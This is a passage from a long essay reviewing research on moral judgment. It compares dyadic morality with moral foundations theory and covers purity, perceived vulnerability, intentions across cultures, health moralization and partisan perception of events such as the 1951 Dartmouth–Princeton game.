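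Gray, Schein and Ward found that people saw more harm in acts when they had to judge them quickly. Participants rated obviously harmful acts such as murder, obviously harmless ones such as taking the bus, and disputed ones such as rubbing feces on a Bible. Half had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the other half had to answer quickly with their gut reaction. If people invented harms to justify their judgments, those with more time should have reported more harm. The result is strong evidence that perceived harm is often an intuition. It doesn't show whether the intuition produced the condemnation or came from it, since people could also condemn an act first and then quickly see harm in it.

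McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, report a more direct challenge. Across three studies, 723 people judged the incest story, gave their reasons, and then answered the questions about harm that Royzman's team had used. The theory of dyadic morality predicts that people will either condemn the act and see harm in it or do neither. This pattern held for 83 percent of participants when McHugh and colleagues counted anyone who agreed with a harm-based reason as seeing harm, but for 45 percent when they counted only people who had mentioned harm themselves.

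Both figures are imperfect measures of perceived harm. Asking about a harm can persuade people to agree that it matters, and people can sense harm without putting it into words. But Schein and Gray say that exceptions to their theory should be rare, and even the measure more favorable to it leaves 17 percent of participants as exceptions.

In the same research, McHugh and colleagues looked for harm that people accept. They asked 613 participants about two people who take part in an activity that could harm either of them, and only half rated this as wrong. They conclude that "wrongless harms" exist. This is less of a problem for the theory than they suggest, because two people who both choose to take a risk, as boxers do, are not a clear case of an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient.

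McHugh and colleagues agree with Schein and Gray that people make moral judgments by putting acts into categories, but they don't think all the acts people judge wrong have harm, or anything else, in common. They compare moral categories to "things to pack into a suitcase." A toothbrush and a pair of socks belong together only because of what someone is trying to do, and people who travel often become quicker at deciding what belongs. Similarly, they argue that children and adults learn that particular acts are wrong by repeatedly encountering them as examples of wrongdoing, and that the judgment becomes automatic with practice.

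On this account, people are dumbfounded about incest because they learn that it is wrong from a society that hardly ever discusses it, so they get plenty of practice condemning it but very little explaining why. Nonmoral judgments can be hard to explain too. Participants in other studies have struggled to say why they classified an imaginary creature as a cat or not a cat.

The account also offers another explanation of the reaction times. Murder may be a typical wrong because people hear it condemned often and consistently, not because it best matches a template of harm. To separate the two explanations, McHugh and colleagues suggest comparing acts that are equally severe but differ in how consistently people have learned to call them wrong. They also predict that the most typical wrongs will change with what a person is doing. For example, a professor would see plagiarism as a more typical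 wrong while grading papers than at other times.

This account is plausible because it is flexible, but that flexibility also makes it hard to refute. Nobody has a complete record of what another person has learned, so a researcher can explain almost any judgment afterward by assuming a suitable history. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot access such a history, and they describe the parallels with other kinds of categorization as more suggestive than conclusive.

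### Purity

Most of the disputed cases concern purity. If purity is a separate foundation, judgments about impure acts should follow a different pattern from judgments about harmful ones. Schein and Gray point out that judgments of harm and purity scenarios were closely correlated, at more than 0.87. In the foundations researchers' own questionnaire, the correlation between loyalty and authority was 0.88, higher than the correlation among the loyalty questions. Schein and Gray say that real taste buds are not like this, since sugar does not taste salty.

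Haidt and his co-authors reply on the SPSP blog that they never described the foundations as sealed compartments. They think evolution gave the mind a "first draft" that culture revises, so they expect concerns to overlap, as when an act seems both degrading and harmful. Schein and Gray object that such a loose theory is compatible with any result. They also note that Haidt had earlier described the mind's moral modules as "little switches in the brain." High correlations between the ratings don't settle the dispute, because some people rate everything harshly, which would make the ratings correlate even if they came from separate processes.

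The role of disgust is also disputed, because Haidt's theory connects it specifically with purity. Schein, Ritter and Gray asked people to rate how disgusting, harmful and immoral various acts were. People rated more disgusting acts as more immoral, but most of this connection, and often all of it, disappeared once the researchers controlled for perceived harm. Schein and Gray point out that cleaning up a baby's diarrhea and giving children tainted blood are both disgusting, but only the second is immoral. The statistical result is less decisive than it looks, because if people see more harm in acts they already condemn, as Schein and Gray argue, harm ratings will predict condemnation well even when something else caused it.

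Experiments that change the act itself avoid some of this difficulty. Young and Saxe varied whether someone acted intentionally. Participants condemned a person who gave peanuts to someone with an allergy much less if it was an accident, but they judged accidental incest almost as harshly as intentional incest. Schein and Gray reply that intention is part of what makes an act harmful, so it should matter more for more harmful acts, and that people regard murder as more harmful than incest.

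Rottman and Young found that people judged harmful acts to be worse when they were larger or more frequent, but that this made little difference to judgments of impure acts. For example, people thought eating a small amount of a dead person's flesh was about as wrong as eating a large amount. Rottman and Young proposed that even a trace of impurity is enough to make an act seem wrong. Schein and Gray suspected that weirdness explained the result, because the impure acts in these studies tend to be bizarre. They think such unusual cases are a poor basis for a theory of morality.

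*Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025), a master's project at the University of Minnesota Duluth, tested that reply. Boots wrote a new set of acts that were both harmful and weird, such as throwing a microwave at a cow. In a pilot study, people found them about as weird as the impure acts and about as harmful as the ordinary harmful ones. Then 314 people rated the wrongness of ten acts of each kind from 1 to 100, seeing either a small or a large version of each act. The table shows one example of each kind of act and the average ratings for all ten.

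| Kind of act | Example | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Punching one person, or 20 people | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Harmful and weird | Releasing one hungry circus bear, or 20, in an elementary school | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Impure | Inappropriately touching one corpse, or 20 corpses | 73.4 | 75.3 |

People rated the large versions of the weird harmful acts about nine points higher than the small versions, so weirdness did not make them insensitive to amount. It did reduce the effect somewhat, since the difference was almost 12 points for ordinary harmful acts. For impure acts, the difference was only two points, too small to distinguish from chance. The impure acts had room to score higher, because their small versions scored about the same as the small versions of the weird harmful acts.

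Schein and Gray could reply that touching 20 corpses may not *seem* much more harmful than touching one. Participants in the main study rated only wrongness, so it can't rule this out, but the pilot study makes the reply less convincing. Pilot participants rated the impure acts as less harmful than the weird harmful ones and about equally weird, yet the small versions of both kinds seemed about equally wrong in the main study. If judgments of wrongness depend only on a broken norm, negative feeling and perceived harm, then negative feeling must have made up the difference. That is possible, but it would mean that for these acts disgust explains much of the wrongness that the theory usually attributes to harm.

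Another criticism is that purity lumps different things together. Gray and colleagues reviewed three decades of research and found about nine different meanings of the word, from respecting God to not eating gross things. Acts that researchers have counted as impure include selling one's soul, pouring urine over oneself, keeping an untidy home and wearing unmatched clothes. Gray and colleagues argue that these acts have only one thing in common, which is that they don't obviously harm another person. A category defined by what its members lack is bound to be a jumble, just as "things that are not cats" would be. They conclude that purity is a loose set of themes in how people talk about morality and cannot be a distinct psychological mechanism.

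This is a serious problem for the purity foundation as researchers usually describe it, and it means results about corpses may not apply to untidy homes. But it does not follow that perceived harm explains people's judgments of all these acts, because purity could cover several different concerns.

### How far harm can stretch

On the SPSP blog, Haidt, Graham and Ditto mainly object that their opponents use two versions of the theory. The bold version says that all morality comes down to harm. They say the version Schein and Gray actually test is that harm is "central," meaning more common or easier to bring to mind than other concerns, which hardly anyone disputes. The meaning of harm has also expanded to cover offenses against persons, groups, institutions and spirits. If impurity is harm to the soul and disrespect is harm to authority, then calling everything harm explains very little,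 and the original question becomes why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places.

Schein and Gray make a similar complaint about moral foundations theory. If purity means a tendency to condemn deviant sex, saying that someone condemns deviant sex because of purity only repeats the observation. They deny that their own concept of harm is empty, since it requires an agent, a patient and damage, and researchers can ask people whether they see each of these. They think people see harm in different places because their beliefs about minds, causes and vulnerability differ.

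*Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It* (Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman, 2023) separates two claims about immorality and harm. The first defines immoral acts as acts that result from perceived harm, so no experiment could count against it. The second, which supporters of the dyadic theory test, is that whenever a person judges an act to be immoral, that person will also perceive harm. This could turn out to be false, because researchers can record what people call wrong without first deciding what morality is. It could also be true of some people and not others. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues add that the wider definition of harm makes it more subjective, so participants decide what counts as harm.

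Researchers can therefore test the claim, but only if they measure harm separately from wrongness. Piazza and colleagues think earlier studies failed to do this because they used everyday words such as "harmful" and "cruel", which already suggest that an act is wrong. Piazza's team instead asked whether an act had caused pain or reduced someone's well-being. They measured injustice with separate questions about whether the act was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest, and also asked about impurity, disrespect for authority and disloyalty.

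In their first study, 155 Americans described something wrong that they had recently witnessed or heard about, and rated it on wrongness, harm, injustice and three other measures. Both harm and injustice predicted how wrong the act seemed, but injustice predicted it better. With the other ratings held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in injustice went with an increase of 0.48 standard deviations in wrongness, compared with 0.29 for harm. The other three measures did not reliably improve the prediction.

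People seldom witness incest or treason, so for the next studies Piazza and colleagues wrote ten scenarios, two for each foundation. Among 206 Americans, ratings of injustice predicted ratings of wrongness in every scenario except consensual incest. Ratings of harm did so in only three, including the two about harm. Across all ten scenarios, each additional point of injustice on a seven-point scale went with 0.47 more points of wrongness, compared with 0.39 for impurity and 0.16 for harm. When the researchers asked another 251 people how "morally wrong" the acts were, harm predicted the answers in seven scenarios, but the three predictors ranked in the same order overall.

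These results count against a theory that bases moral judgment on pain and suffering. They count less against Schein and Gray's theory, which says that suffering amounts to harm only when an agent intentionally causes it. The measure of injustice is also a problem, because "unjust" may be nearly as close in meaning to "wrong" as "cruel" is, which alone would make it a good predictor. The result for impurity is harder to reconcile with the dyadic theory. The theory says that impurity matters because of the harm people see in it, but impurity made a large difference even among acts that people rated as equally harmful and unjust. However, Gray and Keeney have argued that people may use "impure" as another word for immoral.

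Piazza and colleagues also question whether intentionally causing suffering is enough to make an act wrong. A judge intentionally makes a criminal suffer by sending him to prison, and scientists may intentionally hurt animals when they test a vaccine, but many people approve of both. Piazza and colleagues think such acts are wrong only when the agent unfairly puts some interests above others. Schein and Gray answer that people who accept violence often don't see much harm in it. Soldiers may think of their enemies as less than fully human, and people may see an act as helpful overall, as when killing an enemy protects lives at home. These explanations are plausible, but defenders of the theory could use them to dismiss any counterexample unless researchers check that the people who accept the violence really do perceive less harm.

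### One template or several concerns

The two theories explain the same disagreement in different ways. In the dyadic theory, people turn perceived harm into a judgment in roughly the same way, but they perceive different amounts of it. Leaving aside norms and feelings, the theory says:

wrongness for person *i* = *f*(harm perceived by person *i*)

The function *f* has no *i* because everyone shares it. In moral foundations theory, several concerns contribute, and people give them different weights. A simple version with two concerns is:

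wrongness for person *i* = *w*(*i*, care) × harm + *w*(*i*, loyalty) × disloyalty

Suppose someone burns a flag in private, and one person rates the act 2 out of 7 for wrongness while another rates it higher. Under the first formula, the second person must see more harm in it. Under the second formula, the two could agree completely about what happened. Say both rate the act 2 for harm and 6 for disloyalty. If the first person weights harm at 0.9 and disloyalty at 0.1, the result is 2.4. If the second weights them at 0.4 and 0.6, it is 4.4.

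Schein and Gray tested a version of this case by asking people to compare disloyal acts, such as burning the flag in private, with unfair ones, such as signing a secret pledge to hire only people of one's own race. Conservatives judged the disloyal acts more wrong than liberals did and also saw more harm in them. The study fits the idea of a shared template, but it doesn't rule out that conservatives and liberals give loyalty different weights. A conservative who condemned flag burning out of loyalty would also come to see harm in it, through the process of completion that both sides of the debate accept.

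Haidt, Graham and Ditto had further doubts about the 2015 studies, which found few significant political differences. The samples were small, from 79 to 111 people, and Schein and Gray compared liberals with everyone else, counting moderates as conservatives. Both choices made real differences harder to detect, so the results are weak evidence that liberals and conservatives judge in the same way.

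The dumbfounding studies tried to remove the harm from an act, but many participants went on believing that the act was harmful. The studies therefore did not settle whether people share one template or weigh several concerns differently. A better test would change only how much harm people perceive. If they share one template, two people who come to see the same harm in an act should largely stop disagreeing about how wrong it is, whereas part of the disagreement should remain if they weigh several concerns differently.

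The evidence so far supports part of each theory. The experiments with nonsense verbs and with children show that perceived harm can make an act seem wrong, and people perceive harm quickly and in places where researchers had not expected it. But perceived harm is probably not the only thing that matters. Boots found that people's judgments of impure acts hardly depended on the amount of wrongdoing, and Piazza and colleagues found that injustice and impurity mattered even when perceived harm was the same. It is much less certain that there are exactly five foundations, especially since purity may be several things.

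Schein and Gray suggest that research in fetal medicine might narrow the disagreement about abortion, because it bears on whether a fetus can suffer. Such research could help when people disagree about who is a victim, but it would do little when they already agree about the suffering and give it different weight. An AI developer who has only ratings of how wrong an act is cannot tell which kind of disagreement lies behind them.

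## Where perceptions of harm diverge

Two people who share a template of harm can still disagree about who can be hurt, what the agent intended, or whether the act causes any damage. The psychologist Elliot Turiel called beliefs about such questions informational assumptions, because they concern how the world is and not what is right. Belief in witchcraft, which Womick and colleagues mention, is an example. Someone who believes a curse can kill has a reason to condemn cursing that other people lack.

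Some of these differences come from attention or values rather than facts. Suppose two people disagree about whether a neighbor's loud party at night is harmful. They differ over a fact if one thinks the music wakes the baby next door and the other thinks the walls are too thick for that. They differ in attention if both know about the baby but only one thinks of it. They differ in values if both have the baby in mind but disagree about whether its sleep matters more than the party. Evidence can end a disagreement about facts and a reminder can end one about attention, but neither necessarily changes what people value.

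### Who can be hurt

*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin et al., 2026) reports twelve studies of assumptions of vulnerability, or beliefs about who or what is especially liable to be harmed or mistreated. Participants rated how vulnerable people and things were to harm, mistreatment and victimization, each from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The researchers asked who was "especially" vulnerable because, in earlier work, nearly everyone had given ordinary adults the top rating for being able to feel pain.

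The researchers focused on four clusters that come up often in American politics: the Environment, the Othered (people outside the dominant group), the Powerful and the Divine. The table shows average ratings from 932 people and how those ratings correlated with political views. These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means more conservative people gave lower ratings. The last column comes from a second sample of 1,832 religious Americans.

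| Cluster | What people rated | Average rating | Correlation with conservatism | Correlation in the religious sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Environment | Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| The Othered | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| The Powerful | Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
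| The Divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The ratings fell into these four groups statistically. But the researchers had picked the twelve targets with the groups in mind, and they don't claim that the groups correspond to separate mental mechanisms.

The left and the right largely agree on which groups are more vulnerable, but differ on how much more. In *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, Womick told Dolan (2026) that both extreme liberals and extreme conservatives saw transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. The most liberal participants saw transgender people as highly vulnerable and chief executives as almost invulnerable, while the most conservative saw much smaller differences between groups.

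Suppose a liberal rates the vulnerability of immigrants at 4.5 and of police officers at 1.5, while a conservative rates them at 3.5 and 3. Both rate immigrants as more vulnerable, so a survey that asked only which group is more vulnerable would show no disagreement. But when they hear about a violent arrest at the border, the liberal sees only the immigrant as a likely victim, while the conservative also sees the officer as one.

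In another of the studies, with 396 participants, liberals and conservatives gave similar ratings to babies and young children, who averaged 4.6, and to a frying pan and a block of concrete, which averaged 1.4. This is evidence against the idea that the differences in conservatives' ratings look small simply because conservatives avoid the ends of rating scales.

A bigger problem is the phrase "especially vulnerable" in the questions, which can mean either that someone is harmed often or that harm would hurt them badly. Womick and colleagues suggest that liberals emphasize how much more often some groups suffer, whereas conservatives emphasize that anyone can suffer, since rich and poor people both bleed when cut. Both points are true, so some of the difference in ratings may come from which facts people focus on rather than from disagreement about the facts. Asking separately how often and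 how badly people get hurt would help show how much of the difference this explains.

"Mistreatment" also implies that the treatment is wrong, so a rating of vulnerability may already contain a moral judgment. This matters most for sacred objects. In the study with the frying pan, conservatives rated the American flag and the Bible as more vulnerable and more alive than liberals did. The researchers conclude that people see these objects as literally open to harm. But the objects' average rating for being alive was only 1.4 out of 5, compared with 1.06 for the pan and the concrete. Many participants who called the flag vulnerable probably meant that people treat it badly, not that it suffers.

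#### How much vulnerability explains

In one study, 400 people judged six acts, including the long detention of illegal immigrants at the border and the burning of an American flag by students. For each standard deviation increase in conservatism, condemnation was 0.47 standard deviations lower for the acts that liberals typically oppose and 0.39 higher for the acts that conservatives oppose. When the researchers held perceived vulnerability constant, these figures fell to 0.29 and 0.26. Perceived vulnerability was a stronger predictor than conservatism, but about two thirds of the link between politics and moral judgment remained, so the theory that people disagree because they see different victims leaves much of that link unexplained.

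Womick and colleagues also compared their account with moral foundations theory. According to Dolan, 484 people gave their positions on eight disputed issues, such as transgender rights and the regulation of health insurance, and answered questions about vulnerability and moral foundations. Taking assumptions of vulnerability into account improved predictions of people's positions beyond what moral foundations alone could predict. On issues involving the environment and marginalized groups, assumptions of vulnerability predicted positions much better than moral foundations did.

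The comparison somewhat favors vulnerability, because a question about how vulnerable transgender people are is closer to the topic of transgender rights than a general question about loyalty or purity is. The advantage was also uneven. Among the 932 people in the table, after the researchers accounted for politics and moral foundations, the vulnerability ratings explained a further 10 percent of the variation in judgments about acts against the Environment, 5 percent for the Othered, 4 percent for the Divine and 2 percent for the Powerful. Moral foundations theory would predict that purity and authority matter for the last two.

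Another way to separate the two accounts is to change who the potential victims are. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (2018) did this in two studies by specifying whether questions about moral foundations concerned liberals, moderates or conservatives. When the questions concerned conservatives, conservatives put more weight on care than liberals did, at least in the second study. That fits the idea that people share a concern about harm but apply it to different victims. But when the questions concerned moderates, conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than liberals did, which suggests a real difference in values.

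#### First impressions and choices

Assumptions of vulnerability are like the priors that shape color vision because people bring them to new cases and they are stable, at least in the short term. When 758 people repeated the ratings after a week, the correlations between their old and new answers ranged from 0.83 to 0.93.

It is less clear that these assumptions work as quickly as vision does. Womick and colleagues briefly showed 278 people a word such as "rainforest", followed by a Chinese character, and asked them to guess whether the character meant something vulnerable. People tended to guess "vulnerable" more often after words for things they had rated as vulnerable, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.45. But political views correlated only weakly with the guesses (at most 0.18), and more strongly with the ratings (up to 0.43). Quick guesses are noisier than considered answers, which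 would weaken any correlation, but the result still gives only modest support to the idea that liberals and conservatives differ in their first impressions.

The ratings also predicted which charities people chose to support. The researchers asked 186 people to choose between pairs of real charities and promised to donate according to their choices, so participants were not spending their own money. For each additional point of vulnerability people saw in the Divine, their odds of choosing a charity for persecuted Christians were roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as high, depending on the alternative. These charities help believers, though, so the choices may reflect concern for Christians more than a belief that God can suffer. The results for the Environment and the Powerful were in the expected direction, but some were too uncertain to rule out chance.

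Only one of the studies tested whether changing perceived vulnerability changes moral judgment. Its 506 participants read about Nicole French, the chief executive of an investment bank, who is walking to her car when it is almost dark. James Smith, a homeless man standing at the garage entrance, asks her for money, and she hurries past. Before judging her, one group wrote about how she might be vulnerable, another wrote about how he might be, and a third wrote nothing.

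People who had written about the executive's vulnerability rated the wrongness of her behavior 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.34 in the group that wrote nothing. Writing about the homeless man made almost no difference (4.38), probably because people already thought of homeless people as vulnerable.

Nobody in this experiment received new information about the executive, so the change came from a shift in attention. Participants who thought about her safety may have excused her because a woman approached by a stranger at dusk has a reason to hurry, rather than because they saw her as a second victim. The experiment shows that attention to vulnerability can change a judgment by about half a point, but it does not show that such attention causes the differences between liberals and conservatives.

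All twelve studies took place in the United States with mostly White participants. Most were correlational, so people may rate a group as vulnerable partly because they already condemn what happens to it. Where the ratings do reflect beliefs, evidence can test some of them, such as beliefs about how often immigrants or police officers get hurt. Whether God can suffer is also a question of fact, but no survey or experiment is likely to answer it.

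### What the agent intended

People who agree about the victim may still disagree about how much the agent's intentions matter. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett and colleagues (2016) told the same stories to people in ten societies. Two were Western, and eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. In one story, a man puts insecticide in the local water supply, either knowing it is poisonous or believing it is safe. In one version of another story, a man punches a stranger in a crowded market because he wrongly believes the stranger is attacking his son.

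People in Los Angeles almost completely excused reasonable mistakes. People in most of the other societies excused them less, and some societies judged the man who poisoned the water by mistake about as harshly as if he had done it on purpose. This fits poorly with the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that everyone shares a template that includes intention. If people in some societies give intention less weight, they are using a different template, not just filling in the same one differently.

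Clark Barrett, who led the study, later argued against the conclusion that some cultures care less about other people's minds. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), he and Rebecca Saxe point out that every society in the study accepted some excuses, including self-defense. The societies also varied about twice as much in which acts they judged most harshly as in how much they allowed for intention. Americans also sometimes ignore intentions, as when they judge someone who has broken a speed limit.

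Several of the differences between societies may come from different factual beliefs. People who depend on scarce water may think it is reckless to put anything in a shared supply, and so see the man who made a mistake as careless. In many parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest makes crops fail and children die whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet they clearly distinguish killing a neighbor's chicken by accident from killing it on purpose.

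People who doubt the evidence about intentions can also seem not to care about them. Among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, people in legal disputes argue that only God can know why someone broke a rule. Yet Ku Waru parents and young children mention lying and deceit much more often than North American ones do. They seem to care about intentions but distrust people's accounts of them.

Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. When researchers prompted participants to focus on what a character was thinking, the prompt influenced the Yasawa Islanders more than the other groups. The islanders may judge accidents more harshly because they don't usually consider a person's thoughts when they judge an action, although they can.

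People who seem to disagree about blame are sometimes answering different questions. To keep the peace, a community may make a killer's family pay for an accidental death without considering the killer a bad person. American courts similarly distinguish damages that compensate a victim from damages that punish a wrongdoer.

Some disagreement probably remains even when people agree on the facts, because their values differ. In the United States, people disagree about someone who offends a colleague with a remark meant as a compliment. Some think the good intention excuses it, while others think people have a duty to learn what hurts others. To find out how much of the variation between societies comes from such differences in values, researchers could ask people how dangerous they think each act was and how easily the person who did it could have known the danger. If two groups agreed on both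 but still differed over the blame, they would be weighing intention differently.

#### Humans, machines and programmers

An AI system complicates judgments about the agent, because people can think of the machine or of its makers. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the last version, the questions were instead about programming a robot to divert the train.

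| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a statement that the company's engineers had programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants held the repairman and the robot to similar standards. This agrees with thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues, who also found that people blame humans less than robots for doing nothing in such dilemmas. Approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers. Chen and Xie call the drop substantial, but a clear majority still approved in every version. The evidence for a drop is strongest on the question of what should happen, where approval was 10 to 13 points lower than for the robot alone. The differences from the repairman were smaller and could be due to chance.

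Somebody must have programmed the robot in both versions, so the extra statement mainly draws attention to that fact. It is less clear why this made people stricter. Chen and Xie suggest that people may see a program as a rule for every future emergency rather than one desperate choice, which would be a different understanding of what the engineers did. Or people may object in principle to letting a machine decide who lives.

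The participants' written explanations give little support to the second idea as the reason people were stricter about the engineers. Only 5.6 percent of those who judged the engineers gave robots' lack of moral agency as their main objection, compared with 7.6 percent of those who judged the robot alone. The share was highest, at 12.4 percent, among those who judged the robot with the statement about its programming, so the objection may matter more there. These percentages are tentative because a language model devised the categories and the researchers used an AI-assisted procedure to sort the answers.

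People sometimes apply different standards to humans and machines. Kneer and Viehoff found that when resources are scarce, people more often want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. In other cases, two people who seem to disagree about an AI system may be judging different things, one the machine and the other the company behind it.

### Whether the act causes harm

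Beliefs about cause and effect can turn a private habit into a moral issue. Americans long regarded smoking as a personal choice. According to *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025), they began to condemn it morally only when it became clear that secondhand smoke harms children. Children had been exposed to that smoke all along, but people had lacked clear evidence that it hurt them.

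Pratt and colleagues studied this process with 2,055 Americans. They distinguished the harm that poor health might do to the unhealthy person, to other people, and to society as a whole. Participants agreed most strongly that poor health harms the unhealthy person (an average of 5.44 out of 7) and least strongly that it harms others (4.59). Yet in a survey of 700 people, only perceived harm to others reliably predicted whether they treated health as a moral issue. An increase of one standard deviation in that perception went with an increase of 0.50 standard deviations in moralizing.

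This fits a template in which an agent damages someone else, but the measure of harm to others is questionable. It included the statement that unhealthy people "tend to act harmfully toward other people in general." Someone who already looks down on unhealthy people is likely to agree with that, whatever they believe about disease.

In a further survey of 196 people, perceived harm to others predicted moralizing for seven of eight health issues, the exception being access to health insurance. But the connection was strongest for exercise, at 0.55, and weakest for flu shots and staying home when sick, both at 0.21. If beliefs about cause and effect were driving the judgments, the connection should be strong for infectious diseases, which spread from person to person. Part of this pattern may be due to the questions about harm, which concerned poor health in general, since an "unhealthy lifestyle"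 suggests a lack of exercise more than a missed flu shot.

Two experiments provide better evidence. In the first, 196 people read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. Jordan's doctor has said either that the illness is extremely contagious or that it poses no risk to others. Jordan has oozing boils in half the stories and looks healthy in the other half. Contagion accounted for about a third of the variation in how far people saw the behavior as a moral issue. The boils, included to cause disgust, made no reliable difference. However, the doctor's warning changes two parts of the template together, because it makes harm more likely and means that Jordan knowingly puts other people at risk.

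The second experiment began with something few people moralize, the use of sleeping pills. The 282 participants first read about someone named Jordan starting or stopping the pills. They then read that this choice either causes or prevents 2,000 traffic deaths a year from drowsy driving. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of how much sleeping pills are a moral issue rose from 1.49 to 1.70. It rose whether the choice caused or prevented deaths. No group read a second story without deaths, so some of the increase could come from answering the same questions twice. But repetition cannot explain why people came to see the choice as morally worse when it caused deaths and morally better when it prevented them.

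Disagreements about causes are often the most clearly factual, since researchers can measure how a disease spreads or how many drivers crash. People may also disagree because they focus on different causes. Some people condemn obesity because they think being overweight causes widespread suffering, while the body positivity movement blames the stigma. Both could cause suffering, so the two views may not contradict each other. People who agree about a risk can still disagree about how much risk anyone may impose on others, which is a question of value.

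### A dispute about vaccination

Suppose two parents disagree about a law that requires children to get a measles vaccine before starting school. The father supports it and thinks of classmates whose immune systems are too weak for the vaccine, while the mother opposes it and thinks of her own child getting the injection. Neither denies that the children the other has in mind can suffer, so at this point they differ mainly in which children they think about.

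The mother and father may also disagree about a neighbor who refuses the vaccine because she sincerely believes it is dangerous. She is like the man who put insecticide in the water believing it was safe. The mother excuses her because she means well, while the father thinks parents have a duty to find out whether the vaccine is safe. Their values differ here, unless they actually disagree about how easily the neighbor could have found reliable information.

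The factual dispute is about what the vaccine does. The father believes it prevents a dangerous disease, and the mother has heard that it causes autism. Large studies have found no such link, so the evidence favors the father on this point, and the mother could change her mind without changing her values.

She might then accept that the vaccine is safe, keep the vulnerable classmates in mind, and still oppose the law because she thinks the government should not force medical treatment on anyone. A supporter of the dyadic theory could reply that she sees the compulsion itself as a harm. But if the father sees that harm too and considers it small enough to accept in order to prevent measles, more research on the vaccine will not bring them to agree.

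## Why moral differences become conflicts and visual ones seldom do

Parents who disagree about compulsory vaccination may campaign against each other for years, whereas most people who disagreed about the color of the dress soon dropped the subject. In both cases people formed different impressions of the same thing, so different impressions are not enough to cause a conflict.

Five further conditions help turn a difference into a conflict. Each side treats its own impression as fact. People feel that moral claims apply to everyone, and they have no agreed instrument for testing them. The two sides must also live under one law or policy, and strong moral conviction makes people less tolerant and less willing to compromise. A visual disagreement can also become bitter when several of these conditions hold, as one did after a college football game in 1951.

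### Taking an impression for plain fact

Psychologists use the term naive realism for people's tendency to assume that they see the world as it is, with no contribution from their own minds. Someone who assumes this will conclude that anyone who sees it differently is badly informed, irrational or biased.

Dartmouth and Princeton played their last football game of the season on November 23, 1951. Princeton's star player, Dick Kazmaier, left with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player later left with a broken leg. The argument about who was to blame lasted for weeks. A writer in Princeton's student newspaper put most of the blame on Dartmouth and added that "the Dartmouth psychology, however, is not rational itself." A writer in Dartmouth's newspaper thought Princeton was complaining only because its idol had been hurt.

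Hastorf and Cantril, in *They Saw a Game* (1954), surveyed Dartmouth and Princeton students a week after the game between the two colleges. Of the Princeton students, 86 percent said Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36 percent of the Dartmouth students agreed, while 53 percent said both teams had started it. Many of these students had not seen the game and may have been repeating what they had heard. Hastorf and Cantril therefore showed the same film of it to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who marked every infraction they noticed as they watched.

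The two groups counted similar numbers of infractions by the Princeton team, 4.4 and 4.2 on average. But the Dartmouth students counted 4.3 infractions by their own team, while the Princeton students counted 9.8 by the same players. The Princeton students did not watch the film until January, after weeks of hearing that Dartmouth had played dirty, so they may simply have watched the Dartmouth players more closely. Their counts may also have been at least as accurate, since the referees had penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, though yards are only a rough guide to the number of infractions.

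Hastorf and Cantril concluded that there was no single game "out there", and that each version was just as real to the people who experienced it. The first claim goes too far, because the rules define infractions, and a referee could have checked many of them in a slow replay. The second claim fits naive realism well. One Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film could not find the infractions he had read about. He telegraphed the college that someone seemed to have cut an important part, and asked for it by airmail.

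The football students had chosen their colleges and read different newspapers, so they differed in many ways besides their loyalties. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *They Saw a Protest* (2012), avoided this problem by changing what people believed about a video. Participants acted as jurors in a case about whether the police were right to break up a demonstration. The researchers told half of them that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that they were protesting outside a military recruitment center against the rule that kept openly gay people out of the armed forces. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, the researchers had first checked with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story.

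Among people who favored traditional hierarchy and put the community ahead of the individual, 39 percent said the protesters at the abortion clinic were blocking pedestrians, compared with 74 percent for those at the recruitment center. Among egalitarian individualists, the figures were 76 percent for the clinic and 45 percent for the recruitment center. Because only the story differed, this is strong evidence that people's sympathies affected what they reported. But "blocking" is partly a matter of judgment, so two jurors could agree about where everyone stood and still disagree about whether that counted as blocking.

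People with different politics can remember the same event differently, even on questions as concrete as whether someone broke a window. In *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021) showed 351 people the same 87 seconds of peaceful footage from the 2017 Women's March, a protest prompted largely by Donald Trump's inauguration. They then asked how often various things had happened in the footage, including nine mostly unflattering things that had not happened. Trump supporters recalled an average of 1.61 of those nine, compared with 0.90 for everyone else. Broken windows were among them, recalled by 14 percent of Trump supporters and 5 percent of the others.

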